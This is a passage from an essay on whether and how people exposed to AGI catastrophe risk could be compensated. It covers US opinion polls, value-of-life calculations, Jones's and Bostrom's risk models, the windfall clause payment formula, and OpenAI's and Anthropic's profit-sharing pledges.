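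AGI differs from all these cases because its risks fall on everyone. *How self interest and symbolic politics shape the effectiveness of compensation*, a study of payment for nearby housing, explains that compensation can offset costs that fall on a small group, as when neighbours of a waste site receive direct payments. The rest of the country gains from the site and can afford to pay a few thousand people generously. With AGI, there is no safe majority to pay those at risk, and no other community can take on the risk if one refuses.

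### What Americans think of the risk

Most recent surveys on advanced AI cover only the United States. They show that many people see benefits in AI but still want its developers to slow down.

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults interviewed between 24 and 28 September 2026. When asked whether AI technology in the US was developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, 64% said too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but a majority of both said too quickly.

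That question covers every kind of AI, from chatbots to weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports on attitudes to systems closer to AGI. The institute surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, first giving them short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. On superhuman AI, 64% said that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for restrictions, and its descriptions may have influenced the answers, but AP-NORC, which has no such stake, also found a large majority uneasy about the pace.

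The institute also asked people to rate reasons for and against building advanced AI. The top reasons against were human extinction, people becoming enfeebled, and the concentration of power. The top reasons in favour included solving major scientific and social problems and creating abundance. Most people still want to wait, even though the prospect of great wealth already counts in AI's favour. The survey did not test how people would respond to a definite promise of a share of that wealth.

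*My hobby running deranged surveys* reports a less formal set of polls, each of a few hundred Americans. Only 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, and 75% thought it was a bad one. Just 51% favoured a world without scarcity. One reader suggested that people distrust any offer that sounds too good to be true, and another that many people find meaning in having to work. If the first reader is right, a promise of unlimited wealth could win less support than a modest payment.

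### What Americans think of sharing the wealth

Proposals to share the gains are much more popular than AGI itself. Verasight polled 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026 about a bill that would make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public" (*June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026). A random half of the sample read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed the bill, and the other half read only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with Sanders's name and 69% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Among Republicans, 48% supported the Sanders version and 59% the unnamed one (Verasight, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*, 2026).

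Some 46% of the same people were very concerned about AI systems that humans can no longer control or shut down, and another 39% were somewhat concerned. But Verasight asked about the fund and the danger separately, and did not ask whether the fund would make the danger acceptable.

Differences between age groups weakly suggest that people don't see the stock transfer as payment for the risk of losing control of AI. Americans aged 65 and over were the most worried about that risk, with 56% very concerned, compared with 34% of those under 30. Yet only 62% of the older group supported the unnamed version of the transfer, compared with 81% of the younger group. If people saw the transfer as payment for the risk, the most worried group might be expected to support it most. However, older Americans may simply dislike large public funds.

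In the same survey, 81% supported letting the federal government stop a company from releasing an AI system that turns out to be risky, which is more than the percentage who wanted shares. People could support both, so this doesn't show which they would choose, but it is consistent with the experience of places like Gyeongju, where residents got both money and a say.

Verasight's respondents also distrusted the companies' motives. 43% thought the regulations that AI companies have proposed were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. A voluntary pledge to share profits might meet the same suspicion. The stock transfer avoids it because the law would force companies to hand over the shares.

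A much larger survey suggests that people mostly think of such money as help with lost jobs. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports levels of support for 79 economic policies, including a national wealth fund and "data dividends". CSAIP promotes policies for spreading the gains from AI, and it worked with the polling firm Blue Rose Research. Respondents read short arguments for and against a policy, then had to choose a side. Supporters outnumbered opponents for 61 of the 79 policies.

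Policies for workers, such as retraining, were clearly more popular than those that would change who owns or governs AI companies. People also liked policies that hold AI companies responsible for the disruption they cause. These policies are a form of compensation, but for losing a job, which someone can be paid for afterwards. Support for them is weak evidence of what people would accept in return for a chance of dying.

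### The question nobody has asked

None of these surveys asked people whether they would accept a stated risk from AGI in return for a stated share of the gains. The closest is *Should we build ASI*, a web poll about artificial superintelligence. It describes a global vote on whether to build a system with a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of killing everyone. In the utopia, doctors can cure every disease and each person has more wealth than today's richest billionaire.

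The poll states the risk plainly, but it couldn't show whether sharing the wealth affects how people vote, because it has no comparison group that isn't offered the money. The offer also includes very long life and perfect health, and a person might vote yes for those alone.

A better survey would give everyone the same risk and vary only the payment. It might read: "Some companies want to build an AI that could do almost any job. Experts think there is a 5% chance that it would kill everyone. Should the companies be allowed to build it?" One random group would read that the owners will keep the profits. Another would read that, if all goes well, every person on earth will get $2,000 a year. A third would read that everyone will get $500 a year starting now, whatever happens. Each person would see only one version, so nobody would feel that the interviewer was trying to pay them to change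 an answer they had just given.

To help explain the results, researchers could ask people afterwards how dangerous they think the AI is, which would show whether the offer itself had frightened them. They could also run a version that keeps the payment and adds a binding national vote, to test whether control changes how people respond to money.

The survey would also have to include people outside the United States. Two thousand dollars a year is worth far more in a poor village than in San Francisco, so more villagers might accept it. Their acceptance would show that they needed the money but, as Hayenhjelm's objection to cheap compensation suggests, not that they found the risk fair. So the survey should ask both whether the companies may go ahead and whether the offer is fair.

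## How much would people have to be paid?

No survey has asked people what they would charge to accept a stated risk from AGI, so economists have to infer a price from what people are paid to accept other dangers. This method gives a large sum for even a small risk, though a much richer world could perhaps afford it. If the risk is large, there may be no sufficient sum.

### A fair bet

Success-contingent compensation makes AGI a bet for the people it endangers. With probability *p*, a catastrophe happens and you lose something worth *L*. Otherwise you survive and receive a benefit worth *B*. On average you lose *pL* and gain (1 − *p*)*B*, so you break even or better only if

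*B* ≥ *pL*/(1 − *p*).

This is the same rule as in the neighbour's fireworks example, applied to the case where the money arrives whenever there is no explosion. Like ex ante contractualism, it is a standard for judging the bet before anyone knows the outcome.

The hard part is putting a number on *L*. Economists use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from the money people trade for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one death. Suppose 100,000 workers each take an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year for $142. On average, one of them will die as a result, and together they will have received $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, version effective March 2026) gives that value for 2025. The department's value for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has risen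 with prices and real incomes.

The table shows the smallest fair payment per person at several levels of risk, for an American and for someone who lives on $1,000 a year.

| Chance of catastrophe | American (*L* = $14.2 million) | Person living on $1,000 a year (*L* = $180,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $143,000 | $1,800 |
| 5% | $747,000 | $9,500 |
| 10% | $1.58 million | $20,000 |
| 20% | $3.55 million | $45,000 |

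These figures assume that payment is certain if there is no catastrophe. They double if the chance of payment in that case is only 50%.

Paying everyone on earth the American price for a 1% risk would cost more than $1,100 trillion, roughly ten times what the world economy now produces in a year. Companies' pledges so far are worth far less per person. An economy transformed by AGI might be able to afford it, though. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn imagined such an economy giving everyone $40,000 a year. Those payments would take almost 40 years to reach the American price for a 10% risk.

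### Should a poor person's life cost less?

The right-hand column of the table uses a rule of thumb based on *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, in which the economist Charles Jones (2025) values an average American's remaining life at about 180 times what they consume in a year. The same multiple gives $180,000 for someone who lives on $1,000 a year. The multiple is probably lower in poor countries, because people who can barely afford food have little money to spare for safety.

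It is hard to accept that an American would receive almost 80 times as much as a villager for facing the same chance of dying. The value of a statistical life depends on how much money people have as well as on how much they want to live. A family might go without a safer stove because it can't afford one, even though it would mind very much if the house burned down.

A poor country has good reason to use lower values in its own spending. If its health ministry valued each life at $14.2 million, it might spend its whole budget on rare hazards and have nothing left for vaccines. But that reason applies only when people are spending their own limited money on their own safety. With AGI the developer would pay, so the villager's poverty is no reason to pay her less. It only means she would accept less, which was Hayenhjelm's worry about compensation.

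Paying everyone the same amount, as in the $40,000 scheme, avoids putting a lower price on some lives, and the poorest people would gain the most from it. A defender of the lower price could argue that $20,000, which is twenty years' income for the villager, would change her life more than $1.58 million would change an American's. She might therefore accept the smaller sum, but that doesn't mean the developer should keep the difference.

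### When no sum is enough

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks, and it gives strange results for large ones. The formula gives $2.84 million as fair payment for an American to play Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, but most people would refuse to play for that. For a 99% chance of death it gives $1.4 billion, which the recipient would almost certainly not live to use.

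The formula is wrong because it treats every dollar as equally useful, when extra money becomes less useful the more a person has. The first extra $10,000 might pay off a debt, while the hundredth $10,000 might buy a slightly nicer car. Each further increase in risk therefore costs more to offset than the last.

Jones included this in his earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He valued a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times yearly consumption of $40,000. He then varied γ (gamma), which sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of your consumption adds the same amount to your well-being, without limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so your well-being can't rise above a certain level however much you consume.

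With γ at 2, and death scoring zero, the value of a year of life is

*u* = 7 − 1/*c*,

where *c* is your consumption as a multiple of the American average. An average American scores 6, and infinite wealth scores 7. Suppose this American can either keep her present standard of living or take a single chance *p* of death in return for higher consumption for as long as she lives. The bet is fair when (1 − *p*)(7 − 1/*c*) equals 6. For a 1% risk she would need about $2,600 a year extra. For 5% she would need $18,500, for 10% she would need $80,000, and for 14% she would need $1.7 million. Once the risk passes one in seven, no amount of money makes the bet worth taking.

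Jones's own limit is lower because he assumes that people would get richer even without AI. If consumption would have grown by 2% a year anyway, that growth would provide half of what infinite wealth could add, and the largest acceptable risk falls from about 14% to 7.1%. If γ is 3, the limit is 2.6%.

These figures describe people on American incomes. The same function gives a score below zero to anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, which would mean that billions of people were better off dead, so we can't use it to set a price for the girl in Azerbaijan. Jones does conclude, more modestly, that poor people would be more willing to gamble with their lives because extra consumption is worth more to them.

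Some people might refuse to accept even a small risk at any price. A father might accept a dangerous job for better pay but refuse any sum to expose his daughter to the same danger. People who mind danger most also tend to avoid risky jobs, so a price based on the choices of workers who take those jobs will be too low for many others, who can't avoid the risk from AGI.

### Longer lives change the answer

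Medical advances could compensate people for risks that money cannot. In Jones's main model, society decides once whether to use an AI that might immediately kill everyone. If everyone survives, the AI either raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year or makes consumption infinite at once. Jones also considers what happens if the AI halves the death rate, so that people can expect to live 200 years instead of 100. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

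| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the two lower rows, infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only slightly above its level with 10% growth, but doubling the length of life raises it to more than a quarter. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". An extra year of life directly offsets a year that someone might lose, whereas extra money may do little for someone who already has plenty.

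Some people in the industry estimate a 10% chance of catastrophe, which falls between these two sets of results. If γ is 2 or 3, no cash payment could make a 10% chance of extinction worth accepting for an average American, but a doubled lifespan could. A pledge that gives people new medicines may therefore be worth much more than one that gives them dividends.

In another version of the model, an AI delivers 10% growth but carries a 1% risk of extinction in every year of use. If γ is 1, society should run it for 40 years. By then people would be consuming 55 times as much if they survived, but the total risk of extinction would be one in three. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and the total risk would be 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start. Jones made up both yearly risks to show how the choice works, and the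 results depend heavily on them.

The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. Jones points out that many people feel the two are different, and that this could justify accepting less risk.

### Spending the money on safety

A developer that owed every American $143,000 for a 1% risk might do better to reduce the risk. Jones (2025) considers how much the United States should spend to do so. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death would be worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

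How much to spend also depends on how far the spending reduces the risk. Jones's central case assumes a 1% risk that arrives once, in ten years. Safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's national output would remove a quarter of it. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of them it was zero because the risk was tiny or the spending reduced it too little.

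None of this relies on the interests of future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies much more government spending on catastrophic risks.

Safety spending would not remove the need for compensation. In Jones's central case, the country spends almost a sixth of its output for ten years and still faces a 0.67% risk. At $10 million a life, compensation for that risk would be about $67,000 a person.

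### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Economists have also asked when it would be worth launching a superintelligence, given that waiting could make it safer. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

Bostrom, who helped to introduce the girl in Azerbaijan, has since made a much bolder case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects Stuart Russell's comparison with Russian roulette and likens superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease anyway. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. A superintelligence might cure ageing, so Bostrom argues that people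 should compare the risk of building it with the risk of going without it.

The simplest version is a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone's chance of dying in a given year falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07%, and stays there. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching increases life expectancy when

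(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. This is the fair-bet formula with years in place of dollars, where *L* is 40 years and *B* is the 1,360 extra ones.

Most of that 97% comes from the assumption of 1,400 years. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the threshold would be 33%. It would also vary with age. A 75-year-old with ten years left could accept a 67% risk in return for 20 more years, but a child with 65 years left could accept only 24%. Bostrom recognises this conflict, noting that old and sick people should want an earlier launch than healthy young people.

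In the model, a year of life in the thirtieth century also counts as much as next year. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the threshold drops from 97% to about 44%. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the threshold rises to about 72%. Bostrom has replied to critics that the simple model shows only that launching would increase life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable.

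### What the later models change

In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while researchers make the technology safer. Waiting reduces the danger of the launch, but some people die in the meantime. Long delays make sense mainly when the danger starts high and falls slowly but steadily. If it falls very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, waiting achieves little.

One set of results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is based on the 3% discount, a doubled quality of life and some reluctance to gamble with one's lifespan. If the risk of killing everyone starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 1.1 years. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 8.4 years. In both cases the risk at launch would still be roughly one in five. If the risk starts at 5%, it is best to launch immediately.

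These answers allow far more risk than most of Jones's, mainly because they assume much longer lives. In Jones's model, people live to 200 if all goes well, while in Bostrom's they gain more than a thousand years.

The timing of the delay matters too. Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest once researchers have the finished system to test and can use its abilities in their work. He therefore suggests reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another model, developers test the system repeatedly, launching sooner if it passes and later if it fails. This helps only if they are willing to act on bad results, and Bostrom concedes that nobody fully controls the timing. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as by pushing development into secret military projects, and says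 his analysis doesn't support any particular policy.

### Everyone has to get the treatment

All of these calculations assume that a successful launch gives everyone the longer life. If only a tenth of people get it and the rest keep their 40 years, someone with a one-in-ten chance of being included would have an average of 176 years after a success, and the 97% threshold falls to 77%. If only one person in a hundred gets it, the threshold falls to 25%.

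Those figures apply to people who don't yet know whether they will be included. Someone who is sure to be left out has 40 years to live if the launch succeeds and none if it fails, so even a tiny risk makes her worse off. The girl is in this position if her village will never get the new medicines.

Bostrom argues that the worst-off people have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so giving them priority would favour launching sooner. That is true only if the gains reach them. He acknowledges that people in the leading country might benefit more than others, but sets aside the question of how the benefits would be distributed. His argument therefore needs a benefit-sharing pledge, which would have to deliver treatment, or enough money to buy it, to people with no power to demand either.

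### What the bet leaves out

Bostrom's main comparison is with a world in which people keep dying at today's rate. Critics object that medicine might lengthen lives without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of weaker AI. Bostrom says that if it became clear that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to delay AGI for 50 years, since most people could expect to live to see a safer launch. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. In his replies he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait, but noted that it has been slow so far.

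If ordinary medicine would have given the girl 20 more years without the risk, those years don't count as payment and don't belong in *B*.

Critics also object that some outcomes are worse than death, such as a future in which a few people control the AI and use it to dominate everyone else forever. In Bostrom's models, life after a successful launch has positive value, and the worst outcome is that everyone dies. In the simplest model, a 1% chance of a fate as bad as 1,400 good years are good would cancel only 14 good years, so the objection succeeds only if such futures are fairly likely or extraordinarily bad. Some readers replied that rulers with better machines would have no economic use for servants, but that would not stop rulers who enjoyed having power over others.

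People also care about things that outlast them. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for counting only people alive today, and for measuring their well-being instead of asking what they want. The calculation therefore gives no weight to concerns such as Häggström's own for future generations. He thinks the average person would call you mad if you offered them life until the age of 1,000 in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. That is a guess, but it fits the American surveys in which most people wanted to wait for proof of safety.

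Bostrom answers that the interests of existing people are only one part of a fuller moral view, and that he wanted to examine that part separately. He also argues that concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, since grandparents might want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while the young might want to hurry for their grandparents'. This argument covers love between living people, but not the wish that humanity should continue. A disease that killed half the world would give each living person the same odds of dying as a 50% chance of extinction, but only the disease would be sure to leave people who could raise children and pass on their languages.

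Häggström's most serious complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström accepts that asking everyone on earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. When other critics made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery, but that it still helps to work out the odds first. He added that one can study the consequences of launching AI without settling who should decide.

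That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also shows where the comparison with surgery fails. A surgeon who thinks the odds are good still can't operate without the patient's consent.

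## What would a windfall clause require?

The most detailed plan for sharing the gains from AGI with everyone is the windfall clause, a company's promise to donate part of its profits if they become enormous.

Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to the *windfall clause* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about charity and global risks. Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, who wrote with him about the girl in Azerbaijan, then developed it with four colleagues at Oxford. The group published a short paper, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues' *The Windfall Clause* (2019), and a long report with the same title, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues' *The Windfall Clause* (2020). OpenAI helped fund the report and employed its lead author, Cullen O'Keefe.

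### Signing before there is any money

The clause is a contract between an AI company and a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and passes it on. O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign before any of them has a serious prospect of enormous profits. A company that sees a one-in-a-hundred chance of a windfall loses little by promising away part of it, and the promise may immediately improve its reputation with customers, governments and the researchers it wants to hire. One study that O'Keefe and colleagues cite found that companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one.

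Once the windfall is in sight, the same promise becomes very expensive. Shareholders would also find it easier to challenge.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that directors' duty to their shareholders should make a company less willing to sign as its chance of a windfall rises. If the leading companies refuse and only their weaker rivals sign, the clause may never pay anyone.

### The payment formula

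What a company owes each year depends on its profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its own band. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). Its bill has three parts:

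- It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, which is 0.1% of world product.
- It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which takes it up to 1% of world product. That comes to $24.12 billion.
- It owes 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of the company's profit.

These rates are only an illustration. The report's six requirements for any formula include transparency, so that outsiders can easily check what a company owes. The formula should also be sensitive to scale, because a profit that looks astonishing today might be ordinary in a much richer world. It should raise enough money to make a real difference to the problems that motivate the clause. And it should require small payments before the windfall arrives, which is the purpose of the 1% band. These payments give the company and the distributor practice while little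 is at stake, and they make it harder for the company to argue later that it never intended a binding promise. The burden is small, since a typical Fortune 500 company already gives about 1% of its pre-tax profit to charity.

The formula should also leave the company better off whenever it earns more. Suppose a company owed 20% of its entire profit as soon as it passed 1% of world product. In the 2060 example, going one dollar past $2.68 trillion would cost it more than $500 billion, so it would try to stay below that threshold. Separate bands avoid this problem because each rate applies only to the profit within its band.

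Finally, signing should not put a company at a severe disadvantage to rivals that haven't signed. Investors might prefer those rivals, since they could keep all their profits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the distributor shares instead of cash, and letting the company sell new investors preferred shares with a prior claim on the windfall. That would help the company raise money, but the new investors would be paid before the public.

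### What the promise would cost

To estimate the cost of signing in 2019, O'Keefe and colleagues assume that the company has a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060, and that it would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. A payment costs the company less the later it is due, so they reduce each payment by 10% for every year of delay. After 41 years, the first payment counts for about $6.5 billion. Adding all the later payments, which count for less and less, brings the total to $64.9 billion. The company has a 1% chance of owing this money, so the expected cost in 2019 is $649 million.

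That is about 60% more than the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away that year. But the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, as this table shows.

| Change to the assumptions | Expected cost today |
|---|---|
| None | $649 million |
| Divide by 1.1 for each year of delay, the more usual way to apply a 10% rate | $1.1 billion |
| 10% chance of the windfall | $6.5 billion |
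| Reduce payments by 5% a year instead of 10% | $11.9 billion |
| First payment due in 9 years instead of 41 | $18.9 billion |
| 10% chance and first payment due in 9 years | $189 billion |

The date came from a survey of AI researchers about when machines would outperform people at all economically useful tasks. A company that now expects to build AGI within a decade and profit enormously from it would give up far more than $649 million by signing, so signing may no longer be cheap for the leading developers.

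### Who would owe money today?

In 2018 the world economy produced about $85.8 trillion, so payments would have started at a profit of $85.8 billion. In the figures O'Keefe and colleagues use, only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, exceeded that level. It made about $111 billion and would have owed roughly $250 million. Apple, the most profitable technology company, made about $60 billion and would have owed nothing.

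By 2025 the largest technology companies had passed the threshold. World product was about $117 trillion, so a company would have started paying once its profit passed $117 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made nearly $160 billion before tax. It would have owed 1% of the difference, or about $400 million, which is five cents for each person on earth. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia exceeded the threshold by less. No company was close to the 20% band, which would have started at $1.17 trillion, more than seven times Alphabet's profit.

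The formula counts profit from any source, including oil and advertising. A developer that was losing money would owe nothing, however dangerous its models were.

### Would it pay people for the risk?

O'Keefe and colleagues give four public reasons for the clause. It could support people who lose their jobs, limit inequality, keep societies stable during rapid change, and strengthen the norm that companies should develop AI for the common good. They give risk much less attention. In the paper's conclusion, they write that one reason to dislike a concentrated windfall is that "humanity at large will have borne the risk". In the longer report, they also hope that the clause will make developers bear some of the harm they push onto the public, and help compensate the people who suffer it.

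A windfall clause's formula bases payments on profits rather than risk, so a reckless developer owes the same as a careful one with equal profits. The formula also takes money only from developers that succeed, so it adds no financial penalty for causing a catastrophe.

The payments are small, too. Divided among eight billion people, $488 billion is $61 each a year, or roughly $90 in today's money. Under the fair-bet formula, the price of a 1% risk of catastrophe was $1,800 for someone who lives on $1,000 a year. Payments under the clause would take about 20 years to add up to that much, and more than 200 years to cover a 10% risk. These figures assume that the company earns its windfall. In 2019, a 1% chance of $61 a year was worth 61 cents a year, before any discount for the 41-year wait.

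O'Keefe and colleagues consider a similar objection, that the clause can't be both cheap for companies and valuable to the public. They reply that the promise could reassure people even if it never paid out, and that the public should discount distant benefits less steeply than shareholders do. These answers are reasonable if the aim is to keep society stable, but they don't help much if the aim is to compensate the girl for a risk to her life, because she may never hear of the promise and it doesn't make her any safer.

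A larger windfall could fund the $40,000 a year for everyone that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn imagined. In their far richer economy, a single company would owe enough to cover this if its profit reached about 16% of world product. But O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine any company's profit passing even 10%.

The total also depends on how many companies share the profits. Suppose the world economy produces $100 trillion and AGI brings in $4.5 trillion of profit. If one company earns all of it, that company owes $709 billion, or about $89 per person worldwide. If five companies earn $900 billion each, they owe $8 billion each, which adds up to $5 per person. This difference makes sense for a policy against concentrated wealth, but people would have run the same risk in both cases.

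O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three ways to distribute the money. A panel of experts could fund whatever does the most good per dollar, teams of specialists could apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, or a trust could hold the money for every living person equally. They are wary of giving only cash, because some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, appear to do more good for the same money. That is a sensible policy for a charity, but compensation is owed to particular people. If your neighbour owes you $3,000 for the danger from the fireworks, giving the money to someone needier doesn't settle the debt. The equal trust therefore comes closest to compensating everyone at risk.

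Giving people their own legal claim would also protect them from officials who might turn the money down. Union Minière, a Belgian company, made huge profits from mining uranium in the Congo for the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare in the colony. The governor refused, to avoid drawing attention to the size of the company's profits.

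### Why not tax the profits?

One objection to the clause is that governments should tax the windfall instead, because elected governments have a better claim to decide how to spend the money and more power to collect it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall. Their clause would not prevent such a tax, and the longer report suggests that a well-designed global tax should replace the clause, perhaps with an independent body to judge whether a particular tax qualifies.

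Proponents defend the clause mainly on the grounds that it could be adopted sooner than a global tax. It requires the agreement of individual companies, whereas a global tax would need political support in many countries. If governments wait until a company has earned the windfall, that company will also have vast sums to spend on lobbying against the tax.

Another reason for the girl in Azerbaijan to prefer the clause is that governments spend most tax revenue on their own citizens. In 2016, foreign aid made up only 1.2% of the US budget. She can't vote in the United States, and an American tax on an American company would probably bring her very little, while the clause could pay her directly.

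However, a company that signs the clause may expect to pay less tax as a result. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company with a huge windfall might otherwise face heavy taxation or even expropriation, and that to the extent the clause replaces a tax, it improves the company's reputation at no extra cost. In that case, the clause would mainly move money from the company's home country to the rest of the world, which may be fairer but is hard to call a sacrifice by the developer.

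The clause also shares profits but not control of advanced AI. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open who should have that control. Even a generous payment would therefore give people no say over the danger.

### Owning a share before the windfall

Some later proposals, known as predistribution, would spread ownership widely before the profits arrive instead of collecting money from the winners afterwards. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* presents this approach as a step beyond the windfall clause. *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, by Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, likewise calls for distributing AI's benefits before it is too late. Huang works at Anthropic, and Manning works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which developed the clause.

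O'Keefe and colleagues discuss an early version of this idea from the physicist Anthony Aguirre. A public fund would acquire shares in AI companies, pay everyone dividends, and give everyone voting rights that they could not sell. Companies would get used to sharing from the beginning, so they might resist less when profits became enormous. But the fund would cost them more than a pledge they might never have to pay. Buying large stakes would also be very expensive, and boards could try to block it. A compromise would be to keep the clause but base it on a company's market value, so that a company could owe money even in a year without profit.

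Early ownership of shares could also let people receive compensation before a company succeeds. Shares have a price today because investors will pay for a chance of future profits. If a village owned some, it could sell them now to build a clinic, and the buyer would take the risk that the company fails. A windfall clause doesn't allow this because it gives the village nothing to sell. Even with shares, it works only if the owners can sell them, or if a fund sells some for them.

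An organisation called the Windfall Trust has taken up the idea of a trust for everyone. The Future of Life Institute describes a fund that would belong to all of humanity, with a share for everyone born on earth. In the version Anna Yelizarova presented in the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, the fund would pay a basic income to the poorest people first, so the girl would be among the first to receive it, and then gradually raise the minimum for everyone.

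The Windfall Trust's recent work is closer to ordinary policy advice. *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a guide for governments that have no plan for large-scale economic disruption from AI. The Trust's newsletter issue *Brief #14* covers a proposal from Anthropic for dealing with lost jobs. Anthropic suggests wage insurance and capital accounts now, more generous unemployment insurance if joblessness reaches the level of a recession, and payments like a basic income only if joblessness becomes unprecedented. All of this is meant to help with lost jobs rather than to compensate people for the risk of catastrophe.

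No major AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. A project on whether the clause would hold up in seven common-law jurisdictions stopped in 2023 because its author had other research to do, according to *England & Wales & Windfalls*. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that Anthropic instead promised 5% of its shares to a fund within the company in October 2026, subject to stockholders' approval. Unlike a windfall clause, that promise does not depend on the company's profits reaching a set share of the world economy.

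## What have AI companies promised to give away, and what became of the promises?

Two major developers have made large promises instead of adopting a windfall clause. OpenAI promised in 2019 to pass its most extreme profits to a nonprofit, but in 2025 it replaced that promise by giving the nonprofit ordinary shares. Anthropic says about a fifth of its shares are dedicated to the public good, through pledges by its founders and staff and a new fund inside the company.

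### OpenAI's limit on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its April 2018 charter committed it to using any influence over the deployment of AGI "for the benefit of all" and to avoiding uses that unduly concentrate power. The charter described a duty to humanity but did not promise payments to anyone.

In 2019 OpenAI needed far more money than donors were likely to give, so it created a for-profit company that could take investment. It limited what investors and employees could earn from that company, an arrangement known as capped profit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later ones. Once everyone had reached their limit, all further profit would go to OpenAI's nonprofit.

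Few companies return 100 times an investment, so in most industries the limit would have had little effect. It mattered here because OpenAI thought AGI might create vastly more wealth than anyone had invested. The limit was also stricter than the illustrative windfall clause, because the nonprofit would have received everything above the cap, while the clause never takes more than 50% of any band of profit.

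OpenAI weakened this promise before dropping it. The Economist reported in 2023 that the limits would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times would rise to more than 600 times in 2035 and more than 3,800 times in 2045. If the company grew more slowly than 20% a year, the nonprofit would get further every year from the point at which it started to collect.

### Ordinary shares instead

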